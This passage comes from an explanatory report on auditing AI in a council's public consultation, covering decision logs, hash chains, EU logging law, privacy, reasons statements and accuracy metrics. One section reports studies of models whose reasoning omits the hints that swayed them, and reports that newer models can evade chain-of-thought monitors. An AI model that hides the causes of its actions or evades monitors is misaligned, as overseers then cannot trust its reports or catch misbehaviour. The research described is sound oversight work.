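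Civic AI, a framework by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and the Oxford researcher Caroline Green, starts from the machine's decisions instead. Every denial, recommendation or escalation leaves a "decision trace" with the inputs, the rules applied, the sources, a measure of uncertainty and a link to a receipt. Tang and Green give the example of a bot that handles claims after a flood. When it turns down a claim, the claimant gets the link and can see which rule and documents led to the refusal. In the bus consultation, the link would take resident 368 to entry 2207. She knows best what she wrote, so she is well placed to spot a mistake in the entry.

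Tang and Green also want auditors to be able to replay a decision with one click. This works well for a fixed rule about medical receipts. It's less reliable for a language model, which can give different answers to the same input, so a different answer on replay doesn't prove that anyone falsified the log. Replay may also be impossible once the vendor has retired the version that the council used.

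The two designs are fairly easy to combine. A council could store each message once, as Zaghouani proposes, and have every decision trace refer to the message by number. It would still have to add fields for the reviewer and the model version, because neither list contains them.

### How to make tampering visible

The council controls its own log, so the committee has to consider whether someone might have altered it before publication to make the council look better. The standard defence uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 64-character hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

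To chain the log, the council calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the previous entry's fingerprint. SHA-256 is tedious to calculate by hand, so this simplified example uses a log of three entries and only the time of each entry, written as a four-digit number. We add the previous fingerprint to the time, multiply the sum by 37, and keep the last three digits.

| Entry | Time | Calculation | Fingerprint |
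|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI hides the message | 19:42 | (1942 + 0) × 37 = 71,854 | 854 |
| 2. The resident complains | 19:51 | (1951 + 854) × 37 = 103,785 | 785 |
| 3. Moderator B restores the message | 21:40 | (2140 + 785) × 37 = 108,225 | 225 |

At midnight the council publishes the final fingerprint, 225. A week later, someone in the department notices that the resident waited 1 hour and 49 minutes for an answer, and changes the time of the complaint to 21:31, which cuts the recorded wait to nine minutes.

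Recalculating the second entry now gives (2131 + 854) × 37 = 110,445, so its fingerprint should be 445, but the log still has 785. He can replace the 785 with 445, but then the third entry no longer matches, because (2140 + 445) × 37 = 95,645, which gives 645, not 225. If he replaces that as well, the log is consistent again, but its last fingerprint is 645, and the council told everyone it was 225.

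The toy version is easy to cheat because it has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, so a forger could adjust other entries until 225 came up again. SHA-256 has far too many for this to work. A forger could still change an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain, which takes a computer moments even for a million entries, but the result would no longer match the published fingerprint. That fingerprint therefore has to go somewhere the council can't quietly edit, such as an email to all 1,000 residents.

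The council also has to publish the fingerprint at a fixed time. If it publishes the fingerprint with its report three months later, it has had three months to rewrite the log and recalculate the chain to match. A midnight deadline every night cuts that to a few hours at most.

Even an intact hash chain can't prove that the log includes every event or that an entry was true when somebody made it. If a staff member phones a resident and persuades him to withdraw a message, the log may have no entry for the call, and the chain will still pass every check. If the AI names "personal abuse" as the rule but something else triggered the act, the chain will preserve the wrong rule. *Traccia* (2026) describes a logging platform that stores hashes of each input and output, and claims a guarantee that the stored evidence faithfully represents the original interaction. Hashes can't support a claim that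 strong, because they show only that the record hasn't changed since the software made it.

Good design can make it harder to leave actions out of the log. The software can block the AI from hiding a message until the log entry is written, so the AI can't act off the record. The council can also send residents a receipt with the fingerprint of each message they submit, which gives them evidence to show the committee if a message later disappears from the log. Neither measure would reveal an unlogged phone call, but auditors who check samples of the log against other evidence are more likely to find one.

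### The logging duties in EU law

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, in the unofficial online copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The events must be relevant to spotting risks and major modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the product after sale, and to the user organisation's monitoring of its operation.

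Article 12 specifies the minimum contents of a log entry only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. *ComplianceAtlas* treats a longer list, including an operator's identity and risk flags, as mandatory for high-risk systems in general, but this is an interpretation, since Article 12 contains no such list.

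Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 places log-keeping duties on the organisations that use the systems. Six months may be too short for a consultation. If the discussion closes in May and the new buses start running the following January, the residents who lose their stop will begin asking questions after the minimum period has passed. A council should keep the log until the time for complaints and legal challenges ends.

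It also matters who holds the log. *Right to History* (2026) points out that Article 12 seems to assume a central provider, but someone who runs an AI agent on their own hardware is provider, user and overseer at once. A council that runs a downloadable model on its own server is in much the same position, and no vendor holds a second copy of its log. When a council rents its AI, the vendor holds the logs, so the council should write access to them into the contract.

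*Agentic process evidence* notes that keeping a log does not fulfil the separate duty of human oversight in Article 14. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can meet the literal requirements of the logging duty and still be useless for oversight if it omits the relationships a reader needs. The bus log would have this problem if it contained entries 2207 and 2261 but nothing connecting them.

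Few consultations fall under these duties. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include certain systems in education, employment, access to essential services, policing and migration. The closest entry covers AI that helps judges research facts and law and apply the law to a case, and extends to similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration and mediation. The Act's recitals limit this extension to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. An AI that helps an arbitrator decide between a tenant and a landlord would therefore probably count as high-risk. The annex also covers systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote. AI used in a consultation on bus routes fits none of these entries, so the council would have no duty under Article 12 even if it were in the EU.

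Those who do have the duty have been given more time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and does not change that list. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The delay is partly due to late technical standards.

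The main international standard for these logs is ISO/IEC 24970. It reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), and StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, still lists it as a final draft. A European companion standard is further behind. Companies that follow it would be presumed to comply with the Act. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page shows that it went out for comment in May 2026 and is due to be published on 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties begin.

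VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German association of electrical engineers, describes an earlier draft of the international standard. Under that draft, routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention can each trigger an entry. The draft prescribes no format, though an annex offers a sample. The contents that VDE lists are mostly details of software errors, such as error codes, retries and recovery steps.

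The draft seems to offer less on the human side. In the table of contents published by DIN, the German standards body (*Künstliche Intelligenz*, 2025), routine operation has six subsections of triggers and automated monitoring has five, while human oversight has only one. The final version may differ, but a council that followed this draft would still have to decide for itself how to record the rule and the override, because hiding a message about a crossing isn't a software error.

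### Privacy

A log good enough to hold the council to account also records in detail what 1,000 people said about their lives. Removing their names isn't enough to protect their privacy. Many people on a street may know whose son was nearly hit at the Mill Road crossing. If a woman mentions taking the 6:10 bus to the hospital for dialysis, her neighbours can identify her, and most of the other people in her group will remember what she wrote.

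Replacing names with numbers can even make people easier to identify, because the number links each person's messages. Nobody can identify resident 368 from one message, but from five a reader may learn her street, her shifts, her son's age and her opinion of her landlord. If the council removes the numbers from the published version, readers can no longer tell whether seven complaints came from seven people or from one. The council can still provide this information by publishing how many different people raised each theme. Recordings are even harder to anonymise, since many people would recognise a neighbour's voice.

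People may also hold back if they know that a detailed record exists. Zaghouani warns that tracing phrases to individuals could discourage candid speech, especially on sensitive subjects, and he leaves open whether it would increase or erode trust. He doesn't measure these effects, but the worry is reasonable. A driver who thinks the new timetable is unsafe has good reason to keep quiet if his employer might read the log. His silence would distort the result, and the log would not show what he left out.

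Staff also have a claim to privacy. *Engaged AI Governance* notes that recording the individual reviewer could conflict with data protection. A label such as "Moderator B" is a decent compromise for publication because it lets readers compare the two moderators without naming either, although colleagues will still recognize them.

Operators usually deal with all this by keeping three versions.

| Version | Who can read it | The hidden message |
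|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone | One of 20 that the AI hid, and one of 6 that staff restored |
| Redacted log | Anyone | Hidden under rule 4 with a score of 0.81; restored by Moderator B after 1 hour 58 minutes; text replaced by "complaint about a driver and a crossing" |
| Sealed full log | An auditor, ombudsman or court | Both entries in full |

The redacted log is the most useful of these for a councillor or reporter, who would rarely qualify to see the full log. Even under the draft ISO standard, as VDE describes it, outsiders get access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

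Redacting a log would normally break its hash chain, because readers can't recalculate a fingerprint without the missing text. The council can avoid this by giving each message its own fingerprint and building the chain from those. The redacted log then shows the fingerprint in place of the message, and anyone can still check the chain. The council should add a long random number to each message before hashing it, so that nobody can work out a short message by guessing its text and checking each guess against the fingerprint. The council can also delete a message later without damaging the rest of the log.

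Zaghouani suggests applying differential privacy to the published statistics, which means adding small random errors so that nobody can tell from a total whether a particular person is in it. This works well for large numbers but poorly for small counts such as overrides. If the true number is 6 and the published figure might be 4 or 8, the committee learns very little.

He also suggests letting participants choose how much others can see and deleting data that the council no longer needs. Civic AI similarly calls for collecting only what a remedy requires and deleting it on handoff, but its replays need the original inputs. Since a council can't run replays after deleting those inputs, it has to pick a date, keep the full log until then and delete it afterwards.

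The weak point of this arrangement is that the council does the redacting. A department can black out an embarrassing message and claim it was protecting privacy. Each redaction should therefore come with a reason, and someone outside the department, such as the council's archivist, should hold the sealed copy. Before residents write their first message, they also need to know who can read each version and for how long.

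## Publishing the reasons for each intervention

Entry 2207 in the council's log gives a rule number and a score of 0.81. An auditor can use these, but resident 368 wants to know why nobody in her group could read about her son's near miss. A statement of reasons should tell her in enough detail that she can challenge the decision. The council should send it to her when the AI hides her message, and the report should include a version that omits her words.

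### A bad statement and a good one

A usable statement gives the act, the rule, the facts, the alternatives, who approved the act and how to contest it. This one gives almost none of that:

> We have hidden your message because it did not meet our community guidelines. We use AI to keep the conversation safe and respectful for everyone.

The council could send these two sentences to all 20 people whose messages the AI hid, and they would be equally true each time. Resident 368 can't tell which guideline she broke, whether a person looked at her message, or whether she can complain. A better statement might read:

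> At 19:42 on 12 May, our AI moderator hid your message about the number 9 bus from the rest of group 37. It applied rule 4, "no personal abuse". Its input was your message and the five before it, and the explanation it produced cites the word "idiot". We set it to hide any message that scores 0.75 or more for abuse, and yours scored 0.81. The software can prompt people to reword a message instead, but we switched that option off. No member of staff checked your message first. The head of transport consultation approved the rule and the settings. If you think we got this wrong, you can press "Review" and one of our two moderators will reply within 24 hours.

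The sentence about rewording shouldn't claim that the software considered alternatives, because it only compares a score with 0.75. If anyone considered them, it was the council, when it chose the settings. Once residents know that the option to ask for a politer message was switched off, the committee can ask why the council would rather hide messages.

The council should admit that nobody approved this particular act, but it should name the person who approved the threshold of 0.75 so that the committee can question them. If it lists "AI moderator" as the approver instead, the committee will have nobody to question.

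Most of the 400 interventions don't need a statement this long. If the AI prompts everyone who has been silent for three minutes, the council can publish the reason once and list the times. Each hidden message should have its own statement because the messages differ from one another and there are only 20 of them. When Moderator B restores the message at 21:40, she should write a statement for that too.

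### Rules, justifications and a model's own account

The good statement still has a weakness. People use "the reason" for three things that are evidence of different things. The first is the council's rule, "no personal abuse". The second is Moderator B's justification for restoring the message, which is that rule 4 protects participants and the driver isn't one. The third is the AI's account of its own action, which cites the word "idiot".

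The rule shows what the council wanted, and anyone can read it and judge whether "idiot" breaks it. But the rule doesn't show whether the AI followed it.

Moderator B's justification comes from a person who has to answer for it. She may have restored the message because she felt sorry for the mother, and only afterwards thought of the argument about participants. But the committee can question her, compare her answer with her other decisions, and expect her to apply the same reading next time. Her justification also exposes a problem with the rule, which doesn't specify who it protects. Either she has misread it or the council needs to clarify it. Zaghouani would let human facilitators veto anything the AI produces, but only if they document their rationale. A record like hers is a good argument for that condition.

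The AI's account is the hardest to use. When a language model is asked "Why did you hide this?", it generates an answer much as it generates any other text, without a record of its earlier calculation. In some systems one model scores the messages and another writes the explanations, so the model explaining the decision had no part in it. Most people who read the message would guess that it was hidden because of the word "idiot", and a model trained on what people write will tend to give the same explanation, whether or not it is correct.

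*Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) objects that an explanation a voter can't check against the public record is "indistinguishable from persuasion". That seems too strong for Moderator B, whom the committee can cross-examine. But it fairly describes an explanation that cites the word "idiot", until somebody tests that explanation.

### Experiments on what models leave out

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because it comes first, the chain of thought might be a better guide to what caused the answer than an explanation written afterwards. Anthropic tested this in 2025. Young (2026) describes the experiment in *Lie to Me* and repeats it on other models.

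The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice exam question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six types of hint included an expert's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen that answer before, and an answer key in the question's metadata. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

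Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. (Young gives the 25% as an overall rate in this paper but as the rate "for some hint types" in another.) The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer, so the models weren't omitting the hint to save space. In a related test, training made the models rely on hints more, but they still mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

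Other researchers have found higher rates. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Chua and Evans regard this as promising. In Young's own test, the rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%.

The same model has therefore scored 39%, 59% and 74.8% on broadly similar tests. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since Anthropic tested it, and that his definition of a mention was broader. Scores also depend on the judge. On the same 10,276 cases from 12 downloadable models, one AI judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7%, while a combination of keyword matching and three other AI judges found 82.6%. An operator who reads that a model is "75% faithful" should ask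 who measured it and with what hints.

The differences between models and between hints are more informative than any single rate. By the stricter judge, the rate at which the 12 models' reasoning acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained very little of the variation. The models' reasoning acknowledged hints from supposedly stolen answer keys 79.4% of the time, but hints about the model's own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. The second figure is more worrying for a consultation, because an AI that drafts a summary every evening may well see the one it wrote the day before, but is unlikely to see a stolen answer key.

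Residents often see only the final answer, which reveals even less than the reasoning does. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched both the reasoning and the final answer for words connected with it.

| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
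| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

One model, GPT-OSS-120B, used such words in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers. Keyword searches can miss paraphrases, and they can count words like "source" and "evaluation" that appear for other reasons. The task may also exaggerate the gap, because a model that has to pick one of four options has little reason to discuss professors in its answer. Even so, the reasoning is more informative than the visible answer, so a council should log both wherever the vendor provides the reasoning.

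*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested whether the problem occurs without planted hints like these. It used ordinary questions and looked for contradictions, such as a model giving the same answer to two logically opposed questions and justifying it differently each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

Newer models may make this harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's monitorability, meaning how far a reader can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning, "has decreased" compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI stresses that its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often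 overall. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI found that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI researchers attribute the decline partly to design choices, training methods and the wish to save computing costs. The researchers add that a model's ability to alter its reasoning doesn't prove that it intends to deceive. Computing costs matter for councils because a long written chain of thought is easier to check but more expensive, so a vendor with millions of customers has an incentive to shorten it.

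Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reports on monitorability are filed with the EU's AI Office, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). A council that rents a model could ask the vendor for the same information.

None of these experiments involved a moderator or a summary of public comments, so the percentages don't apply to those uses. The experiments do show that a model's account can omit a cause that researchers know was there. The council can still publish that account, but it should label it as text the AI produced, as the good statement does with "idiot", and look for other evidence of the cause.

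### Removing an input and running the step again

The council can get that evidence by changing the message and checking whether the AI still hides it. It tries this on entry 2207, with invented scores, and keeps the ending "at the Mill Road crossing" in each version.

| Version of the message | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The idiot driving the number 9 nearly killed my son" | 0.81 | Hidden |
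| "The man driving the number 9 nearly killed my son" | 0.78 | Hidden |
| "The idiot driving the number 9 nearly hit my son" | 0.52 | Left up |
| "The man driving the number 9 nearly hit my son" | 0.47 | Left up |

The AI still hides the message when "idiot" is removed, but leaves it up, with the insult, when "killed" is removed, so the AI's account was unfaithful. This affects more than group 37, because an AI that reacts to "killed" will also hide other people's warnings about dangerous crossings, which are probably the messages the council most needs to read. A committee that had been given only the word "idiot" would have discussed civility and missed this problem.

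The test works the same way on a summary, where the inputs are whole comments and the aim is to find which ones a phrase came from. Zaghouani calls it a knockout test and makes it one of five stages in this tracing. The software first splits the summary into short clauses. It scores how similar each clause is to each comment, then removes the likely sources and generates the clause again. It also notes where participants explicitly referred to one another. Finally, it combines the evidence into a confidence score, which people calibrate against examples they have traced by hand. A reader can start from a clause and find its sources, or start from a comment and find what it influenced. A result would look something like "likely influenced by contributions 47 and 92, confidence 0.78", with a margin of error.

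A summary can closely match a resident's comment without being based on it. If she writes "the last bus should leave later" and the summary contains nearly the same words, the model might have written that sentence anyway, from other comments or from its general knowledge of what people want from buses. Only the knockout test can show whether the sentence depended on her comment.

Testing influence by removing comments also has problems. Suppose seven people asked for a later last bus. If the software removes only one of their comments, the phrase stays in the summary, so each of the seven appears to have had no influence. The software has to remove all seven comments together to detect their influence. With 1,000 residents, there are too many possible groups to test, so the pipeline first picks candidates by their similarity to the summary. It might therefore never test a comment that influenced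 the summary without resembling it.

The output also varies by chance, as it does when an auditor replays a decision, so the council would have to run the step perhaps 20 times with the comment and 20 times without it, and compare how often the phrase appears.

Zaghouani illustrates the pipeline with an invented transport consultation of 200 people, 12 of whom want better access for disabled passengers. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but not wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The group's similarity score is 0.52, below the 0.7 he suggests as a warning level, and the software offers three new wordings. He estimates that knockout tests add 50–60% to the cost of tracing by similarity alone. He puts the total AI fees at about $80 for 5,000 participants, which is far less than staff time would cost a council.

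### Rules that anyone can rerun

A council that needs all these tests to find out what its AI did could also use a simpler system. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, argues that if people can't replicate a computation in practice, nobody can justify it to them. He thinks large language models can't be replicated in this way because of their vast number of hidden parameters. He might prefer an ordinary algorithm that does the job approximately, even where a language model does it better, except for frequent, low-stakes decisions.

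His argument conflates two kinds of replication. A council with a downloadable model and fixed settings can often rerun a step and get the same output. That would reassure resident 368 that nobody had tampered with the result, but she would still need a calculation she can follow to understand why her message disappeared.

Syed and colleagues propose seven criteria for choosing which arguments each voter sees before a vote when there are too many to read. Each criterion has a test that an auditor can run.

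| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| Determinism | Run the rule twice on the same data and get the same list |
| Evidence locality | Change an argument outside the stated neighbourhood and get the same score |
| Author blindness | Swap the authors' identities and get the same ranking |
| Semantic abstinence | Replace every text with a code and get the same list |
| Reproducibility | Rebuild any past list from the archive |
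| Contestability | Break any score into parts, each with public evidence |
| Configurability | Give two voters different settings and get two different, correct lists |

Their rule starts with the number of people who endorsed an argument. It then adds half the endorsements of every argument that this one supports or rebuts. The half is a setting that each voter can change. Their worked example happens to be about night buses, and these are the arguments in favour of extending the service:

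| Argument | Endorsements | Added for links | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift workers are stranded after 23:00 | 46 | 0 | 46 |
| Night buses reduce drink-driving crashes | 31 | 4.5 (rebuts a noise objection with 9) | 35.5 |
| The city already has the vehicles, so the extra cost is small | 12 | 19.5 (rebuts a subsidy objection with 39) | 31.5 |
| Shift workers are mostly on low incomes | 4 | 23 (supports the argument with 46) | 27 |
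| Fewer cars at night lower emissions | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If the screen has room for two arguments, the voter sees the ones about shift workers and crashes. Someone who wants to know why the emissions argument is missing can read the last row, which states the reasons completely and accurately because the sum produced the list. A dispute can end in only three ways: the count is wrong, a link is wrong, or the objector dislikes the rule itself and can argue about it in public.

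The usual objection is that such rules do the task less well, and it has some merit. Grossi concedes the point in principle. Syed and colleagues accept that the Habermas Machine, the experimental AI mediator, can find more common ground than a human mediator, but they don't think this is enough. People don't defend the secret ballot as the most accurate way to measure opinion, and Syed and colleagues think a binding vote likewise needs a procedure that people can check before anyone asks how well it performs.

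They measured what share of the reasons in circulation appeared on a voter's list in about 17,000 simulated runs, and compared their rule with a procedure that reads a label on each argument and picks the list for coverage. Their rule scored about 0.03 lower on a scale from 0 to 1 (the abstract gives 0.035 and the main text 0.031). They conclude that no other procedure could do much better. That's slightly too confident, because the comparison procedure takes the best-looking argument at each step and isn't guaranteed to find the best list.

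When every submission contained a proper reason, the rule covered no more reasons than a random selection did. It did better when many submissions contained no reasons, and it put the useful arguments nearer the top. In another run, a quarter of the voters coordinated to flood the system with similar arguments, and coverage fell from 0.81 to 0.34. Coverage was slightly higher, at 0.44, with a version that gives a link more weight when more people have asserted it. The voters were all software agents, so these results are weak evidence of how real voters would behave.

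The rule also disadvantages minorities, because a new argument with no endorsements and no links to endorsed arguments scores zero, however good it is. Voters can at least see this happening, but the argument still doesn't appear.

More importantly, a rule of this kind can only choose and rank comments, so it can't condense 1,000 of them into two pages. A rerunnable rule for abuse, such as a list of banned words, would also have hidden the message about the crossing just as quickly. A council might sensibly use published rules to decide which comments other groups see, and keep the language model for the summary, with knockout tests on the phrases that matter most. Syed and colleagues similarly allow a model to label people's arguments when they submit them, so that they can see and correct the labels, but give it no part in choosing what voters read.

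### Europe's experience with published reasons

The EU has tried publishing reasons on a far larger scale, for social media. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a company that hosts users' content must send a user a statement of reasons when it removes their post, makes it less visible or suspends their account. The statement must cover the restriction, the facts, any use of automated tools, the legal or contractual ground, and the ways to appeal. Unlike the good statement above, it doesn't have to list alternatives or identify who approved the decision.

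All but the smallest online platforms also send their statements to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. In its first 100 days, the eight largest social media platforms submitted 353 million statements, or about 40 a second. That is too many to write individually, so the platforms fill in a form, mostly by choosing from fixed lists.

The form made it easy to give vague answers. Its first version had a category called "scope of platform service", which covered matters as different as nudity and language requirements. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million records from November 2023 and concluded that the database left platforms a great deal of discretion over how much they revealed. To protect privacy, the records also leave out the posts, so readers can't judge whether a stated reason fits. The bus council's redacted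 log will have the same problem, but the council has only 20 hidden messages and can at least describe each one.

In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared those 353 million records with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that a remarkable fraction of the data was inconsistent, and that X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. A mismatch gives a regulator something specific to ask about, though it doesn't show which source is wrong. The council can allow the same check by publishing its statements separately from its totals, so that readers can spot a discrepancy if, for example, the report counts 20 hidden messages but there are only 17 statements.

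The platforms' reports were hard to compare because each company chose its own categories. The Commission has since imposed standard templates, with data collection from July 2025 and the first reports due in early 2026. Templates make it easier to add up the reasons, but they don't ensure that the reasons are true.

The EU's Court of Justice came closer to the question of faithfulness in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's creditworthiness. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.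 If the company claims a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much she may see.

The ruling concerns automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so it probably doesn't cover a message that disappeared for two hours. But the kind of explanation the court had in mind is very close to the result of a knockout test, and the council could give resident 368 such an explanation in one sentence: "Our AI would have left your message up if you had written 'hit' instead of 'killed'."

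## Measuring errors and whose views the result represents

The council's explanation to resident 368 covers only one message. To judge the whole consultation, the transport committee needs figures on how often the AI made mistakes and whose views reached the summary. Even when the counts are accurate, the rates can mislead if the council divides by the wrong total.

### What to divide by

The staff reversed 6 of the AI's acts, which the council can accurately report as 1.5% of all 400 interventions or 30% of the 20 hidden messages. It should publish the 30% figure, because the denominator should contain only acts that staff could have reversed. Suppose the other 380 interventions were mostly prompts sent to quiet residents. Nobody can take back a prompt that someone has already read, so including the prompts lowers the reversal rate, and a councillor who reads "1.5%" will assume that the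 staff almost always agreed with the AI.

The report owes its readers these figures, each with its denominator:

| Figure | Calculation for the buses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per participant | 400 ÷ 1,000 residents | 0.4 |
| Interventions per group | 400 ÷ 100 groups | 4 |
| Share of messages hidden | 20 ÷ 10,000 messages | 0.2% |
| Reversal rate | 6 ÷ 20 hidden messages | 30% |
| Override rate | 6 ÷ hidden messages that staff reviewed | 30% if they reviewed all 20; 100% if they reviewed only 6 |
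| Errors against human coding | 15 missed comments ÷ 60 on wheelchair access | 25% missed |
| Coverage of minority views | 5 small themes in the summary ÷ 9 that residents raised | 56% |

The reversal rate is the share of hidden messages that somebody later restored. The override rate is the share of reviewed messages on which the staff disagreed with the AI. A low override rate can mean that the AI's decisions were sound, or that staff clicked "agree" without reading the messages.

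Reports should show how much groups differ, as well as the average. If 90 groups had 2 interventions each and the other 10 had 22 each, the average would still be 4. The committee would want to know about those 10 groups, especially if they all came from the same estate. Small counts also vary by chance. If staff restore 4 of 20 hidden messages next year, the reversal rate will fall from 30% to 20%, but that is very weak evidence that the AI has improved.

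### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose each resident ends the discussion by writing one comment to the council, and the AI tags the 1,000 comments by theme. A person who reads them all finds that 60 raise wheelchair access. The AI tags 50 comments with that theme, 45 of them correctly.

Precision is the share of the AI's tags that are right, here 45 ÷ 50 = 0.90. Recall is the share of the relevant comments that the AI found, here 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. The F1 score combines them:

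F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.90 × 0.75 ÷ 1.65 = 0.82

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two numbers. An AI that tagged all 1,000 comments would have a perfect recall of 1 and a precision of 0.06. The ordinary average would be 0.53, but F1 would be 0.11.

Operators sometimes publish the simple agreement rate instead, which makes the AI look better than it is when a theme is rare. The AI made 20 mistakes here (15 missed comments and 5 wrong tags), so it agreed with the human reader on 98% of the comments, but an AI that never tagged anything would have agreed on 94%.

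F1 also gives equal weight to the two kinds of mistake. If the AI had tagged 72 comments and got 54 right, its precision would be 0.75, its recall 0.90, and its F1 still 0.82. But it would have missed 6 comments instead of 15, which matters a lot to the people who wrote them. The council should therefore publish precision and recall separately for each theme.

Checking precision takes much less work than checking recall. Someone can read the 50 tagged comments in an hour or so, but finding the 15 missed ones means reading the other 950. A random sample of 200 of those 950 would contain about three missed comments, too few for a reliable estimate. For a theme the council particularly cares about, staff may have to read every comment.

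The same problem affects the hidden messages. If the staff reviewed all 20 and were right each time, the AI's precision was 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70. Its recall depends on how much abuse it left up, which someone can estimate by reading a sample of the other 9,980 messages. If 2 out of 500 sampled messages are abusive, the AI probably missed about 40 in total, and its recall was around 0.26.

### The test of Consult in Scotland

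*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested the British government's tool on the Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, which drew over 2,000 responses to six open questions. The average F1 score was 0.76, but its meaning depends on what the researchers compared the AI with.

Scottish policy staff revised Consult's proposed themes over several rounds before the tool assigned themes to responses. Six expert reviewers then divided the responses among themselves and saw each one with Consult's choices already ticked. They could change the ticks before saving, and the median review took 23 seconds. The evaluation treated the saved choices as the correct answer.

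Makinson and colleagues calculated F1 for each response and averaged the scores. If Consult chose themes A and B and the reviewer saved A, B and C, precision was 1, recall was two thirds, and F1 was 0.8. They left out responses with no themes, for which F1 can't be calculated. Reviewers changed nothing in 60% of responses.

The "human coding" was therefore human editing, although the BBC's *AI tool put to test sifting public views on botox and fillers* suggests that people coded the responses from scratch when it reports "nearly identical" results to those of humans set the same task. In an earlier test, described in the UK government's Consult record, people labelled the responses themselves. The AI matched a supervisor's themes 62% of the time, while the two human labellers matched them 70–73% of the time.

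DSIT told journalists that 0.76 is "widely considered 'good'". Makinson and colleagues are more careful, writing that there is no set definition of a good score and citing web pages that give different thresholds. They also offer a better benchmark, which is how well two people agree with each other. In an earlier evaluation of Consult, two reviewers had an F1 of 0.81 and chose exactly the same themes for 62% of responses. Competent people disagree often enough on this task that nobody should expect an AI to score 1.

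### Small themes inside a good average

For the second question, the evaluation reports how many times reviewers added and removed each theme, so we can calculate each theme's recall.

| Theme | Responses, according to reviewers | Of these, found by Consult | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 329 | 259 | 0.79 |
| A | 250 | 234 | 0.94 |
| C | 142 | 107 | 0.75 |
| E | 74 | 57 | 0.77 |
| F | 71 | 42 | 0.59 |
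| D | 62 | 48 | 0.77 |
| G | 57 | 36 | 0.63 |
| I | 21 | 13 | 0.62 |
| H | 12 | 11 | 0.92 |
| J | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |

Pooling all the labels for this question gives an F1 of 0.817, but Consult missed half of the ten responses that raised theme J. The pooled score would have barely changed if it had missed all ten, falling to 0.814. Small themes don't always do badly, as theme H shows, and with only ten or twelve responses, a couple of labels make a large difference to a theme's score. The evaluation also replaces the names of the themes with letters, so readers can't tell whose concern Consult missed.

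Makinson and colleagues put more weight on the ranking of themes than on exact counts, because they think policy depends more on which themes are common. For this question no theme moved more than one place, and they describe the effect of the differences on rankings as negligible. However, the top two themes swapped places. Consult put A first, with 318 responses to B's 277, while the reviewers put B first, with 329 responses to A's 250. A minister who asked for the public's main concern would have got a different answer depending on which ranking was used. A ranking also can't show that a small theme has disappeared, since theme J comes last whether it has ten responses or none.

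F1 also leaves out views that have no theme of their own. Reviewers could label such responses "Other", and they added this label to 14% of responses. They used it 793 times in all, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added it, they also removed the label "No Reason Given", so Consult had recorded no reason where a reviewer found one.

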